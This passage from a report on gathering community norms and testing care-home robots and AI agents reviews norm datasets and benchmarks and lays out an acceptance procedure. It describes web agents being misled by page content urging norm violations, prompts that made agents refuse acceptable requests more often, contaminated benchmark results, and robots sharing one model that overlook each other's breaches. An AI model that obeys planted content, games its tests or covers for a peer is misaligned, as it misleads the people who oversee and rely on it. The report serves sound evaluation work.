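The builder needs this many ratings per scenario because individual opinions vary. If their standard deviation is 2 points on the scale from 0 to 9, an average of 10 ratings has a standard error of 2/√10, or 0.63 points. That is almost as large as GPT-4.5's average error of 0.68, so the builder often couldn't tell whether the model or the survey was wrong. With 40 ratings, the standard error falls to 0.32.

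The ratings are fairly cheap. At 10 seconds each, 22,200 ratings take 62 hours, which costs about $930 at $15 an hour, or about $18,500 for twenty countries. Finding suitable people is probably harder, since crowdwork websites have few workers in many countries, and those workers tend to be younger and better connected than the rest of the population. Somebody also has to translate the scenarios and replace those that don't fit, such as scenarios set in a church when the country has few churches.

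The number of ratings needed rises steeply when norms depend on conditions. Adding three yes-or-no conditions to each scenario, such as whether the other person is older, creates eight versions and raises the total for one country to 177,600 ratings. Separate averages for four regions or age groups would require four times as many. Programs can easily generate more scenarios from existing ones, as SNIC did when it turned 51 checked scenes into 9,000 questions, but this adds no human judgements.

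Careful data collection also requires training the workers. Before workers could start on the main NormBank task, Ziems and colleagues reviewed 2,502 trial submissions and wrote 75 to 200 words of feedback on each, or roughly 190,000 to 500,000 words in total. The workers earned a median of $30 an hour.

### Norms of a trade and norms that nobody writes down

Judgements about specialised norms cost more to collect because fewer people know the norms and each judgement takes longer. A crowdworker who rates singing on a bus in 10 seconds costs about 4 cents, so 40 ratings cost $1.67. Suppose a nurse earns $40 an hour and needs three minutes to read a case about entering a resident's room, give a verdict and note what would change it. Each judgement then costs $2, so three nurses cost $6 per case, not counting time spent discussing disagreements. A lawyer who charges $200 an hour and spends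 ten minutes on a contract clause costs about $33 per opinion.

A small project can afford these amounts. For $1,200, three nurses could judge the 200 cases needed to test accuracy and flips. It may be harder to get the nurses away from their work and to write realistic cases without revealing private details about residents.

Norms that nobody thinks to mention are hard to collect, even with more money. People write about conflicts and surprises, so a collection taken from forums or advice columns contains many disputed norms and few that everyone follows without thinking. Lourie and colleagues warn that both fiction and non-fiction probably misrepresent the situations people meet, so they chose accounts of real events. But the forum they used has a similar bias, since people go there only when they doubt or dispute what someone did.

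The instructions for Social-Chem-101 and NormBank partly address this problem. Having to explain a norm to a five-year-old forces people to state the obvious. Asking people when an ordinary action would be out of place can reveal conditions that a direct question would miss. A nurse who sees nothing to say about opening curtains might remember the resident who gets migraines if asked when opening them would be wrong.

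### What tests in other cultures show

*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* reports one of the most realistic recent tests. It compares models' advice with a human panel's on 3,023 Danish dilemmas from a radio programme, where three guests advise listeners about problems with partners, neighbours and colleagues. Each model received only the dilemma and a request for advice. A language model then extracted the separate suggestions from each answer, and another, Gemma 3, matched them with the panel's. Gemma 3 was also one of the models tested, so the matching may have favoured its answers.

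The score is the average of two numbers. The first is the number of matching suggestions divided by the total number that the panel and the model made. The second is the share of suggestions mentioned by both on which they took the same side, for or against. Mistral Small scored highest, with 0.568, while GPT-5 scored 0.521. Odin Large, from a Danish company, scored lowest, with 0.484, so a local supplier does not guarantee better knowledge of local norms.

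These scores understate how well the models did. If the panel makes eight suggestions and a model makes the same eight, with one match each, the first number is 8/16, or 0.5, and the second is 1, so a perfect copy scores only 0.75. If the model adds eight sensible suggestions of its own, the first number falls to 8/24 and the score to 0.67. The measure therefore penalises long answers, which probably helped Mistral Small.

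The ranking also can't show how much the models lack knowledge of Denmark in particular, because it includes no dilemmas from another country for comparison and no second Danish panel, which might well have disagreed with the first. The guests may also have avoided unpopular opinions because they were speaking in public.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers about the values of many countries with survey data on six dimensions. On nearly all of them, the models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of the scale, while the survey scores were more spread out. A model that gives every country about 50 out of 100 will be almost right about a country at 52 and badly wrong about one at 90, so a close match for one country doesn't show that the model has specific information about it. Using a language that matched the culture usually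 improved the answers.

Values differ from norms, so a model that wrongly estimates how much people in a country value hierarchy might still correctly describe how they greet a grandmother. But the result gives reason to doubt that a builder can adapt an agent to a country just by naming the country in the prompt.

The evidence is thinnest for languages with little digital text, which none of the five datasets covers. In 2023, ChatGPT had some trouble even with Chinese, which has plenty of text. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated its English conversations 4.41 for naturalness, against 4.15 for conversations written by people. Its Chinese conversations scored 3.78, against 4.50 for those written by people. Newer models write much better Chinese, but a similar gap may well remain in languages with little text.

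### Unstable measures of cultural fit

Even the measurements may be unreliable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's apparent cultural leaning stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option.

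Khan and colleagues compared the effects of the format changes with the differences between countries. With answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the distance between two neighbouring options. The format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that. A model might therefore look closer to Japan in one format and to Brazil in another.

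They also tested whether agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others. When they grouped models and countries by only a few cultural dimensions, the groupings were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions they included. They could not reliably make a model answer like people from a given country, even with prompts optimised for this. The answers were erratic and did not resemble those of any human population.

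In a further case study, Khan and colleagues re-examined a claim about how models value human lives. Earlier researchers had made models choose between options such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. The main findings did not hold up when the models could also say they were indifferent.

All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the questions are about opinions and values. People's survey answers also depend somewhat on format, and the comparison with differences between countries doesn't measure how much. Still, the results cast doubt on any claim that a model "has Western values" or "fits Indonesia" if the claim rests on one questionnaire in one format. The finding that models place all countries near the middle might also look different with other wording. A builder should test the model on local norms, in the format the robot will use, and include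 the changes of wording and order from the flip test.

### Filling the gap with a model

Since human judgements are scarce, it's tempting to have a model supply the norms. Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues (2022), in *NormSAGE*, built a system that does this in several steps:

1. It splits a transcript into pieces of five lines and has GPT-3 write down the norms that each piece suggests.
2. It asks GPT-3 whether each norm is correct, and discards those with a probability of "yes" below 70%.
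3. It asks GPT-3 whether the conversation supports or contradicts the norm, or is irrelevant to it, and discards norms that seem irrelevant.
4. It removes near-duplicates.

The full system produced more than 20,000 norms. Crowdworkers rated its norms 4.6 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.8 for norms from GPT-3 without the checks or extra guidance on phrasing them.

The method depends on good transcripts. Private conversations are hard to obtain, so Fung and colleagues used many television programmes along with Chinese messages, phone calls and online videos. One norm about India, that a host should keep offering food to guests who decline, comes from *Outsourced*, an American comedy about a salesman sent to India. The norm may be right, but an American script is weak evidence for it. Another entry, that Taiwanese people eat a heavier lunch, describes a habit rather than a norm.

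In a further check, people familiar with two cultures saw pairs of contrasting norms with the cultures' names removed. They matched the norms to the right culture about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But people can also recognise a stereotype, so a correct match doesn't prove that the norm is real.

The transcripts that NormSage uses contain information that GPT-3 may lack, but the method's check is circular. If GPT-3 has learned a false norm, it may write the norm down and then confirm it. The check works least well for cultures the model doesn't already know, which are the ones where a builder most needs new data.

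Self-checking can remove false norms from a model's list, but it can't add missing ones. Suppose a community has 100 norms, and a model asked to list them gives 70 of them and 20 false ones. If a self-check removes half of the false ones, the share of correct entries rises from 78% to 88%, but the list still lacks the same 30 norms. If the builder then trains a model on this list and tests it on questions made from the same list, the model may score nearly 100% even though it has learned only 70% of the community's norms. At least the test cases therefore have to come from people.

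### Synthetic conversations

NormDial used human checking to reduce the problem. Li, Subramanian and colleagues started with 50 norms that experts had written about Chinese conversation, such as how to apologise or respond to a compliment. ChatGPT extended the list and then wrote American counterparts. Native speakers with at least ten years' experience of each culture corrected or removed the bad ones, which left 133 Chinese and 134 American norms. Finally, ChatGPT invented situations for each norm and wrote conversations in which someone follows or breaks it.

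The human check catches false norms but does little to find missing ones. Because ChatGPT derived the American norms from the Chinese ones, an American norm with no Chinese counterpart had little chance of being included. If a builder started from American norms to cover a less documented culture, the list would probably miss that culture's most distinctive norms. Writing another thousand conversations would add variety in wording and setting, but no new norms.

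The labels were also often wrong. ChatGPT marked which turns broke the norm, and annotators checked 200 conversations in each language. Only 54% of the turns it marked as violations in Chinese, and 51% in English, were violations. Many of the others only led up to one, so a model trained on the raw labels might learn to object before anyone had broken the norm. Newer models would probably label more accurately, but someone would still have to check a sample.

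Writing the conversations by hand takes longer. The average writer needed more than an hour to write 20, so all 4,231 would take more than 210 hours and cost more than $3,100 at $15 an hour. Li, Subramanian and colleagues doubt that people could do so much creative work without tiring. Even so, it would be reasonable to ask people to write a few hundred conversations about one care home.

### Borrowing norms and asking the community

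Data from a similar culture can provide a first draft. A builder working in Norway might start with the Danish dilemmas, since the two countries share many everyday situations. But cultures that agree on one matter may differ on another. Khan and colleagues cite research showing that cultural dimensions are only partly correlated and that much of the variation is specific to each country. Borrowed norms are also easy to apply in the wrong place or situation. A robot that followed the Danish habit of not chatting on public transport might seem rude in a town where passengers usually talk to each other. Even in Denmark, people consider it fine to chat when the train is late.

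Local people can check borrowed norms much faster than they can write new ones. If ten people each spend 15 seconds on each of 200 norms, the check takes just over eight hours of work in total. They can check norms a model has proposed in the same way. This removes the false ones, but again it will not find norms missing from the list.

The best way to find those norms is to ask the community directly, and a care home is small enough for the builder to ask nearly everyone. Useful questions include what the last newcomer got wrong, what annoys people although nobody says so, and when a usually acceptable action would be out of place. The builder should ask residents and staff separately, because residents may resent a norm that suits the staff. Ziems and colleagues recommend giving the people affected by a norm control over checking it.

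Two separate lists also give a rough idea of how many norms are missing from both. Suppose the staff name 40 norms, the residents name 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The staff named 20 of the residents' 30, or two thirds. If they also named two thirds of all the norms, there are 60. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so about ten are missing. This is probably an underestimate, because both lists are likely to omit norms that people follow without thinking. The robot will still have to learn some norms by making mistakes or by watching people.

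### Whether a crowd's average has any authority

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi, a model they released in 2021, on several existing collections, including Social-Chem-101, Moral Stories and Scruples. Users described an action in a sentence, and Delphi returned a judgement such as "rude", "ok" or "wrong". Ziems and colleagues found that it rated yelling and asking people about their sex lives as inappropriate, although passengers yell on roller coasters and doctors sometimes have to ask such questions.

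Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) objected to the project itself in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, arguing that averaging crowdworkers' opinions does not create ethical authority. Better context would not answer this objection, because a majority can still be wrong. A bare verdict of "wrong" also presents the opinion of certain people, in one country and at one time, as if it applied to everyone.

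Delphi's developers replied that the model describes how people judge actions and does not prescribe how anyone should act. They also pointed out that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, so how machines might learn moral judgement is worth studying. Forbes et al. and Ziems et al. likewise present their datasets as descriptions of what people expect.

That defence works only if the answer specifies whose judgement it describes. A survey can test the claim that most American crowdworkers in 2020 considered something rude, but "it's rude" leaves out the people and the date. An average can also misrepresent the group. If half of the raters give an action 0 out of 9 and half give it 9, the average is 4.5, the same as if everyone had rated it near the middle. Keeping the individual votes, as Scruples does, avoids this.

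Residents are the right people to ask whether a care robot may enter without knocking, and a description of their views gives the robot most of what it needs. Such a description is less adequate when a norm is harmful. If the residents agree that a newcomer may not sit with them at lunch, an accurate survey will record this as a norm of the home, but the people responsible for the home still have to decide whether the robot should help enforce it.

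## Testing the whole agent before relying on it

A builder can use labelled cases from the community to check how well a model answers questions about the community's norms. But a care home robot whose model answers well can behave badly towards residents, because its software still has to turn the answers into actions and its task may conflict with the norm.

Small errors also add up. Suppose a robot has discovered 95% of the norms that matter, identifies the right one in 90% of situations, reasons from it correctly 95% of the time, and acts correctly on the verdict 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, every step goes right in

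0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.772

or about 77% of situations, although no single score was below 90%. The figure could be as high as 90% if the errors all fall on the same difficult situations, or as low as 75% if they never coincide. With independent errors, a task that involves five such situations would go entirely right only 27% of the time. Not every mistake causes a breach, since a robot that picks the wrong norm may still do the right thing by luck. But nobody can work out the robot's conduct from the separate scores, so the builder has to test the whole agent.

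### Turning an answer into an action

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the software around an agent's model, which turns its answers into actions, the "harness". Suppose the model replies that the robot should knock, wait for an answer and then enter. If the robot has commands for knocking and entering but none for waiting, the harness may drop the middle step. The model gave the right answer, but the robot walks in on the resident.

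*NormAct* (Zhao, Song et al., 2026) tests conduct of this kind in 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. A model acts as the planner and receives a first-person picture, a copy with numbered objects, a goal and a list of available commands. It has to return a sequence of commands, and only these count towards the score, so a plan that jumps the queue fails even if its explanation mentions politeness.

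In every scene, the planner can reach the goal either by keeping a norm or by breaking it. In one scene, for example, it has to get to a bin across the road, with a crosswalk in view. Each planner tried each scene with no reminder, with a broad reminder ("Please follow traffic rules") and with the rule itself ("Remember to use the crosswalk when crossing the road"). The table gives average percentages for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro.

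| | Norm kept | Norm kept and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 24.7 | 20.3 |
| Broad reminder | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| Rule stated | 63.8 | 50.6 |

Without a reminder, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, but in 47% of all trials they reached it while breaking the norm. A test that measured only task completion would count those norm-breaking trials as successes too.

The last row is the best evidence on turning norms into actions, because a planner that has the rule in its prompt can't fail because it doesn't know the rule. Stating the rule made almost no difference on the road, where the planners kept to the crosswalk in 37.3% of trials without a reminder and 38.7% with the rule. They may have misread the picture or failed to plan the detour. Execution was much less of a problem in NormGym, where GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time when told the norm, but it only had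 to choose single moves on a grid.

Some of the NormAct scores depend on debatable criteria. Without a reminder, no planner returned the mop after cleaning the floor or washed the plate after eating bread from it. The trial ends when the planner treats its task as complete, so the test can't show whether the robot would have done so later. In another task, the planner has to get a toy but someone is in the way. It passes both checks by speaking to that person, even if it never gets the toy, so the 97% success rate with the rule stated is probably too high.

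### When the goal and the norm compete

Stating the norm can also make a robot worse at its job. In one NormAct task, the planner is lost and has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, so it can follow the norm but fail the task by asking nobody. When Zhao and colleagues stated the rule, the share of trials without an interruption rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share that also reached the goal fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

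Across all tasks, the planner kept the norm but missed the goal in 4.4% of trials without a reminder and 13.2% with the rule. An automatic classifier sorted the failures by cause. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials to 12.5%, while failures in which the planner gave up the goal for the norm, or the norm for the goal, rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A builder who adds norms to the prompt therefore has to measure task success again.

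The same trade-off appears in CASA, a test of web agents built around norms from 17 countries, which Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) present in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*. In 618 requests, the user asks for something that breaks a norm, such as a loudly ticking clock as a present for new parents in China, where people consider clocks unlucky gifts. The agent should point out the problem.

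As an ordinary chat assistant, GPT-4o mentioned the problem in 18% of shopping requests and 57% of requests about discussion forums. As a web agent, it did so in only 8% of each. This may be partly because the agent's prompt asked for the next action on a web page and gave examples that involved no sensitive norms. When the researchers changed the examples and told the agent to stop and explain if a request violated a norm, the figures rose to 26% for shopping and 51% for forums. The new prompt also made some models less helpful with acceptable requests. GPT-4, for example, gave a helpful response to 72% of acceptable shopping requests, down from 91%.

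Agents that noticed bad requests were still often misled by bad information. In a second part of CASA, the request was harmless, but the web page contained only unsuitable gifts or comments that recommended breaking the norm. GPT-4o followed the page in 46% of shopping cases and 57% of forum cases. The improved prompt lowered the shopping rate to 32% but did not change the forum rate. A care robot could face the same problem if a visitor told it that nobody in this home knocks.

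All the models in CASA date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o completed less than 10% of ordinary web tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about the far more capable agents of 2026. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and people checked only ten of its judgements for each measure. The comparison between chat and action is still worth repeating with any new model, since it takes only two prompts.

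### Noticing that a norm applies

An agent can know a norm and be able to follow it, yet not notice that the situation calls for it. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice, using 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos. The model doesn't have to act, only to choose the most appropriate next action and the best reason for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so the norm of helping conflicts with the need to keep a safe distance.

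Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested, got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 25.3% for always picking the same option. The researchers then examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions. More than 70% of the errors came from poor judgement about norms, and less than 25% from misperceiving the scene.

The gap between models and people on this test probably exaggerates how often models would misjudge an ordinary situation. Rezaei and colleagues deliberately made the test harder by removing questions that a model could answer without the video. The models also saw only one frame per second and heard no sound. All the annotators came from the United States, so a high score would mean agreement with American judgement. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

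Zhao and colleagues tried several ways to help Gemini 3 Pro identify the norm. Giving it five norms retrieved from NormBank raised compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Giving it a short description of the relevant facts, such as "water is running" in the faucet task, raised compliance to 67.1%. This fits the finding that models mostly perceive the scene correctly, since a model may detect the running water but fail to use that fact when choosing an action.

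The comparison somewhat favours descriptions, because people wrote them and not all are neutral. The description for the private-room task tells the planner to consider whether it should enter, which is close to stating the norm. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms suited the scene. Retrieval did help in EgoNormia, where GPT-4o's score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% when the prompt contained solved cases from similar scenes, but only to 41.3% with random cases. A builder should therefore probably retrieve solved cases from similar scenes and have the software report who is present, what they are doing and whose things are in view.

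Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion weights to write such hints automatically, using the picture and the goal. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and with its hints, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rose to 50.2%. But a wrong hint could mislead a planner that would have behaved well without it.

### Following a written policy every time

When the norms are written down, a test can focus on whether the agent follows them. τ-bench and its successors aim to do this. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes them as sharing one design, in which a language model plays a customer. The agent talks to this customer and uses software tools to look things up and change records, and it must follow a policy in its prompt. For example, a customer may ask an airline agent to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel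 and rebook.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, ran each task several times, because an agent that follows the policy today may break it tomorrow. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the chance that *k* of those trials, picked at random, are all successes is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials scores 80% for *k* = 1, but C(8, 2)/C(10, 2) = 28/45, or 62%, for *k* = 2. The benchmark averages this over all tasks.

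GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single trials on the shop tasks, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row at the same task was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. This is more useful to know than the average, because a builder can restrict the agent to the tasks it does reliably.

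Scores have risen since then. In April 2026, Steel.dev's *tau bench*, a third-party tracker, listed the leading model, Step-3.5-Flash, at 88.2%, and GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 63%. The scores come from different test setups, so the ranking is unreliable. They also seem to be single-trial scores, which don't show how often an agent would succeed eight times in a row.

τ-bench can miss violations of social norms because it checks only whether the final state of the database is correct and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it returns an item without the customer confirmation that the policy requires. Similarly, checking the final state of a room wouldn't show whether a robot knocked before collecting a tray. NormAct avoids this problem by examining every command, and a builder's own test should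 do the same.

Later versions are closer to conditions in a care home. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks where the customer can also operate the equipment, so the agent doesn't control everything that happens. *τ-Voice* tests agents that listen and speak at the same time. But all these policies are explicit. A score of 100% would show that an agent can follow a rulebook, but the agent might still miss norms that the rulebook leaves out.

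### An acceptance procedure

Published tests can help a builder choose a model, but none of them covers the norms of a particular home or the robot's own harness. Before relying on the robot, the builder should test the finished system there, or in a close copy, as follows:

1. List the norms with residents and staff, and write down the harm that breaking each would cause. For each norm, decide how often the home could tolerate a breach. Interrupting the news once a month may be acceptable, but giving someone the wrong medicine is not.
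2. For every norm, set up tasks that the robot can complete either by keeping the norm or by breaking it. Run them once with the norm in the prompt and once without.
3. Vary the wording of requests and measure the flip rate. Also vary the people involved and their backgrounds, including cases where another culture's norm would require a different action.
4. Record every action, and score norm-keeping and task success separately. Repeat each task, since one success may be luck.
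5. Have at least five people from the community judge the recordings independently. Ask some of them to do the same tasks, so that there is a human standard for comparison.
6. Decide in advance when the robot must ask a person, and test whether it does.
7. Keep some cases hidden from everyone who works on the prompts, and use them only for the final test. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the harness or the norms.

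The second step helps to locate a fault:

| Without the norm in the prompt | With the norm in the prompt | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks it | Keeps it | The robot doesn't know the norm or doesn't notice that it applies | Keep the norm in the prompt |
| Breaks it | Breaks it | The robot can't carry out the norm, or the goal wins | Change the commands or the goal, or block the action |
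| Keeps it | Breaks it | The statement of the norm misleads the model | Reword it |
| Keeps it | Keeps it | None found so far | Run more trials |

The third pattern could be due to chance, because the difference is small. In NormAct, planners turned off the faucet 56.7% of the time after a broad reminder about conserving resources and 53.3% of the time after the specific rule.

The builder has to keep results for different cultures separate. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did especially well on norms from the United States, so a good average could hide poor conduct towards residents from elsewhere. If the judges in the fifth step disagree, the builder should add that situation to the list of those in which the robot asks, rather than settle the matter by a three-to-two majority.

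The list for the sixth step should include at least irreversible actions, conflicts between serious norms, and cases where the robot can't determine a relevant fact, such as whether a resident is dressed. It should also specify whom to ask and what the robot should do if nobody answers, which is usually to wait. The test has to count unnecessary questions as well as missing ones, because staff who get forty questions a day will start approving them without reading them.

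Keeping test cases hidden from an agent can be difficult. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed all of one agent's results after its maintainers found test cases among the examples in the agent's prompt. The same thing could easily happen in a care home if an engineer copied a few difficult test cases into the prompt to correct the agent's answers and then reported the improved score.

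### What 300 trials without a breach prove

Suppose the robot passes 300 trials without breaking a norm. If its true rate of breaches were 1%, the chance of such a result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5%. A flawless run of 300 independent trials is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 1%. For other numbers of trials without a breach, dividing 3 by the number gives a good approximation. If one breach occurs in the 300 trials, the rate could be as high as 1.6%.

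For the company with 25 robots that each make 1,000 norm checks a day, a 1% breach rate would mean 250 breaches a day. That may be tolerable if they are all small lapses in etiquette. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a breach.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble the robot's real work. Running 30 scenes ten times each gives 300 trials, but if each scene always ends the same way, they count as only 30, and the true failure rate could be nearly 10%. Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but a simulator leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. Zhao and colleagues say their scenes lack sensor noise, long interactions and changing relationships.

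For the most serious norms, testing can't show in a reasonable time that breaches are rare enough, so the builder should make them impossible where that can be done. τ-bench does this for some of its rules. For example, if an agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. In a care home, a medicine cabinet could open only with a nurse's code.

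### Robots that share a model

In a home with several robots, one might correct another, as people do when somebody jumps a queue. This works less well if the robots make the same mistakes. Suppose one robot breaks a norm in 5% of situations and a second robot, watching it, overlooks 10% of those breaches. Breaches would then go uncorrected in 0.5% of situations. If both robots run on the same model and make the same misjudgements, the second might overlook 60% of the breaches, which would raise the figure to 3%.

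The tests of conduct described here don't show whether robots with the same model make the same errors, because they test one agent at a time. Even in NormGym, scripts control all the other figures in the café. Such robots would plausibly share many errors, since even models from different companies made correlated errors when they rated everyday norms, and copies of one model have the same training. Two robots may also share a harness, in which case a norm missing from one prompt will be missing from the other.

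The overlap could be smaller if the robots see or remember different things. The second robot may have a better view of the resident, or may have been told off for the same mistake last week. But these differences, like a majority vote, probably help little with a norm that the model consistently gets wrong.

A builder can stage breaches to test whether two robots share a blind spot. The robot meant to correct others watches recordings of a person breaking a norm and of the other robot making the mistakes it made in the acceptance test. If the checking robot reports the person's breaches but misses the other robot's, the two probably share a blind spot. It may help to use a different model for the checking robot, or to give it the written norm and the record of actions without the other robot's explanation. For serious norms, a person should still review a sample of what both robots considered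 acceptable, because neither will report a breach that both overlook.
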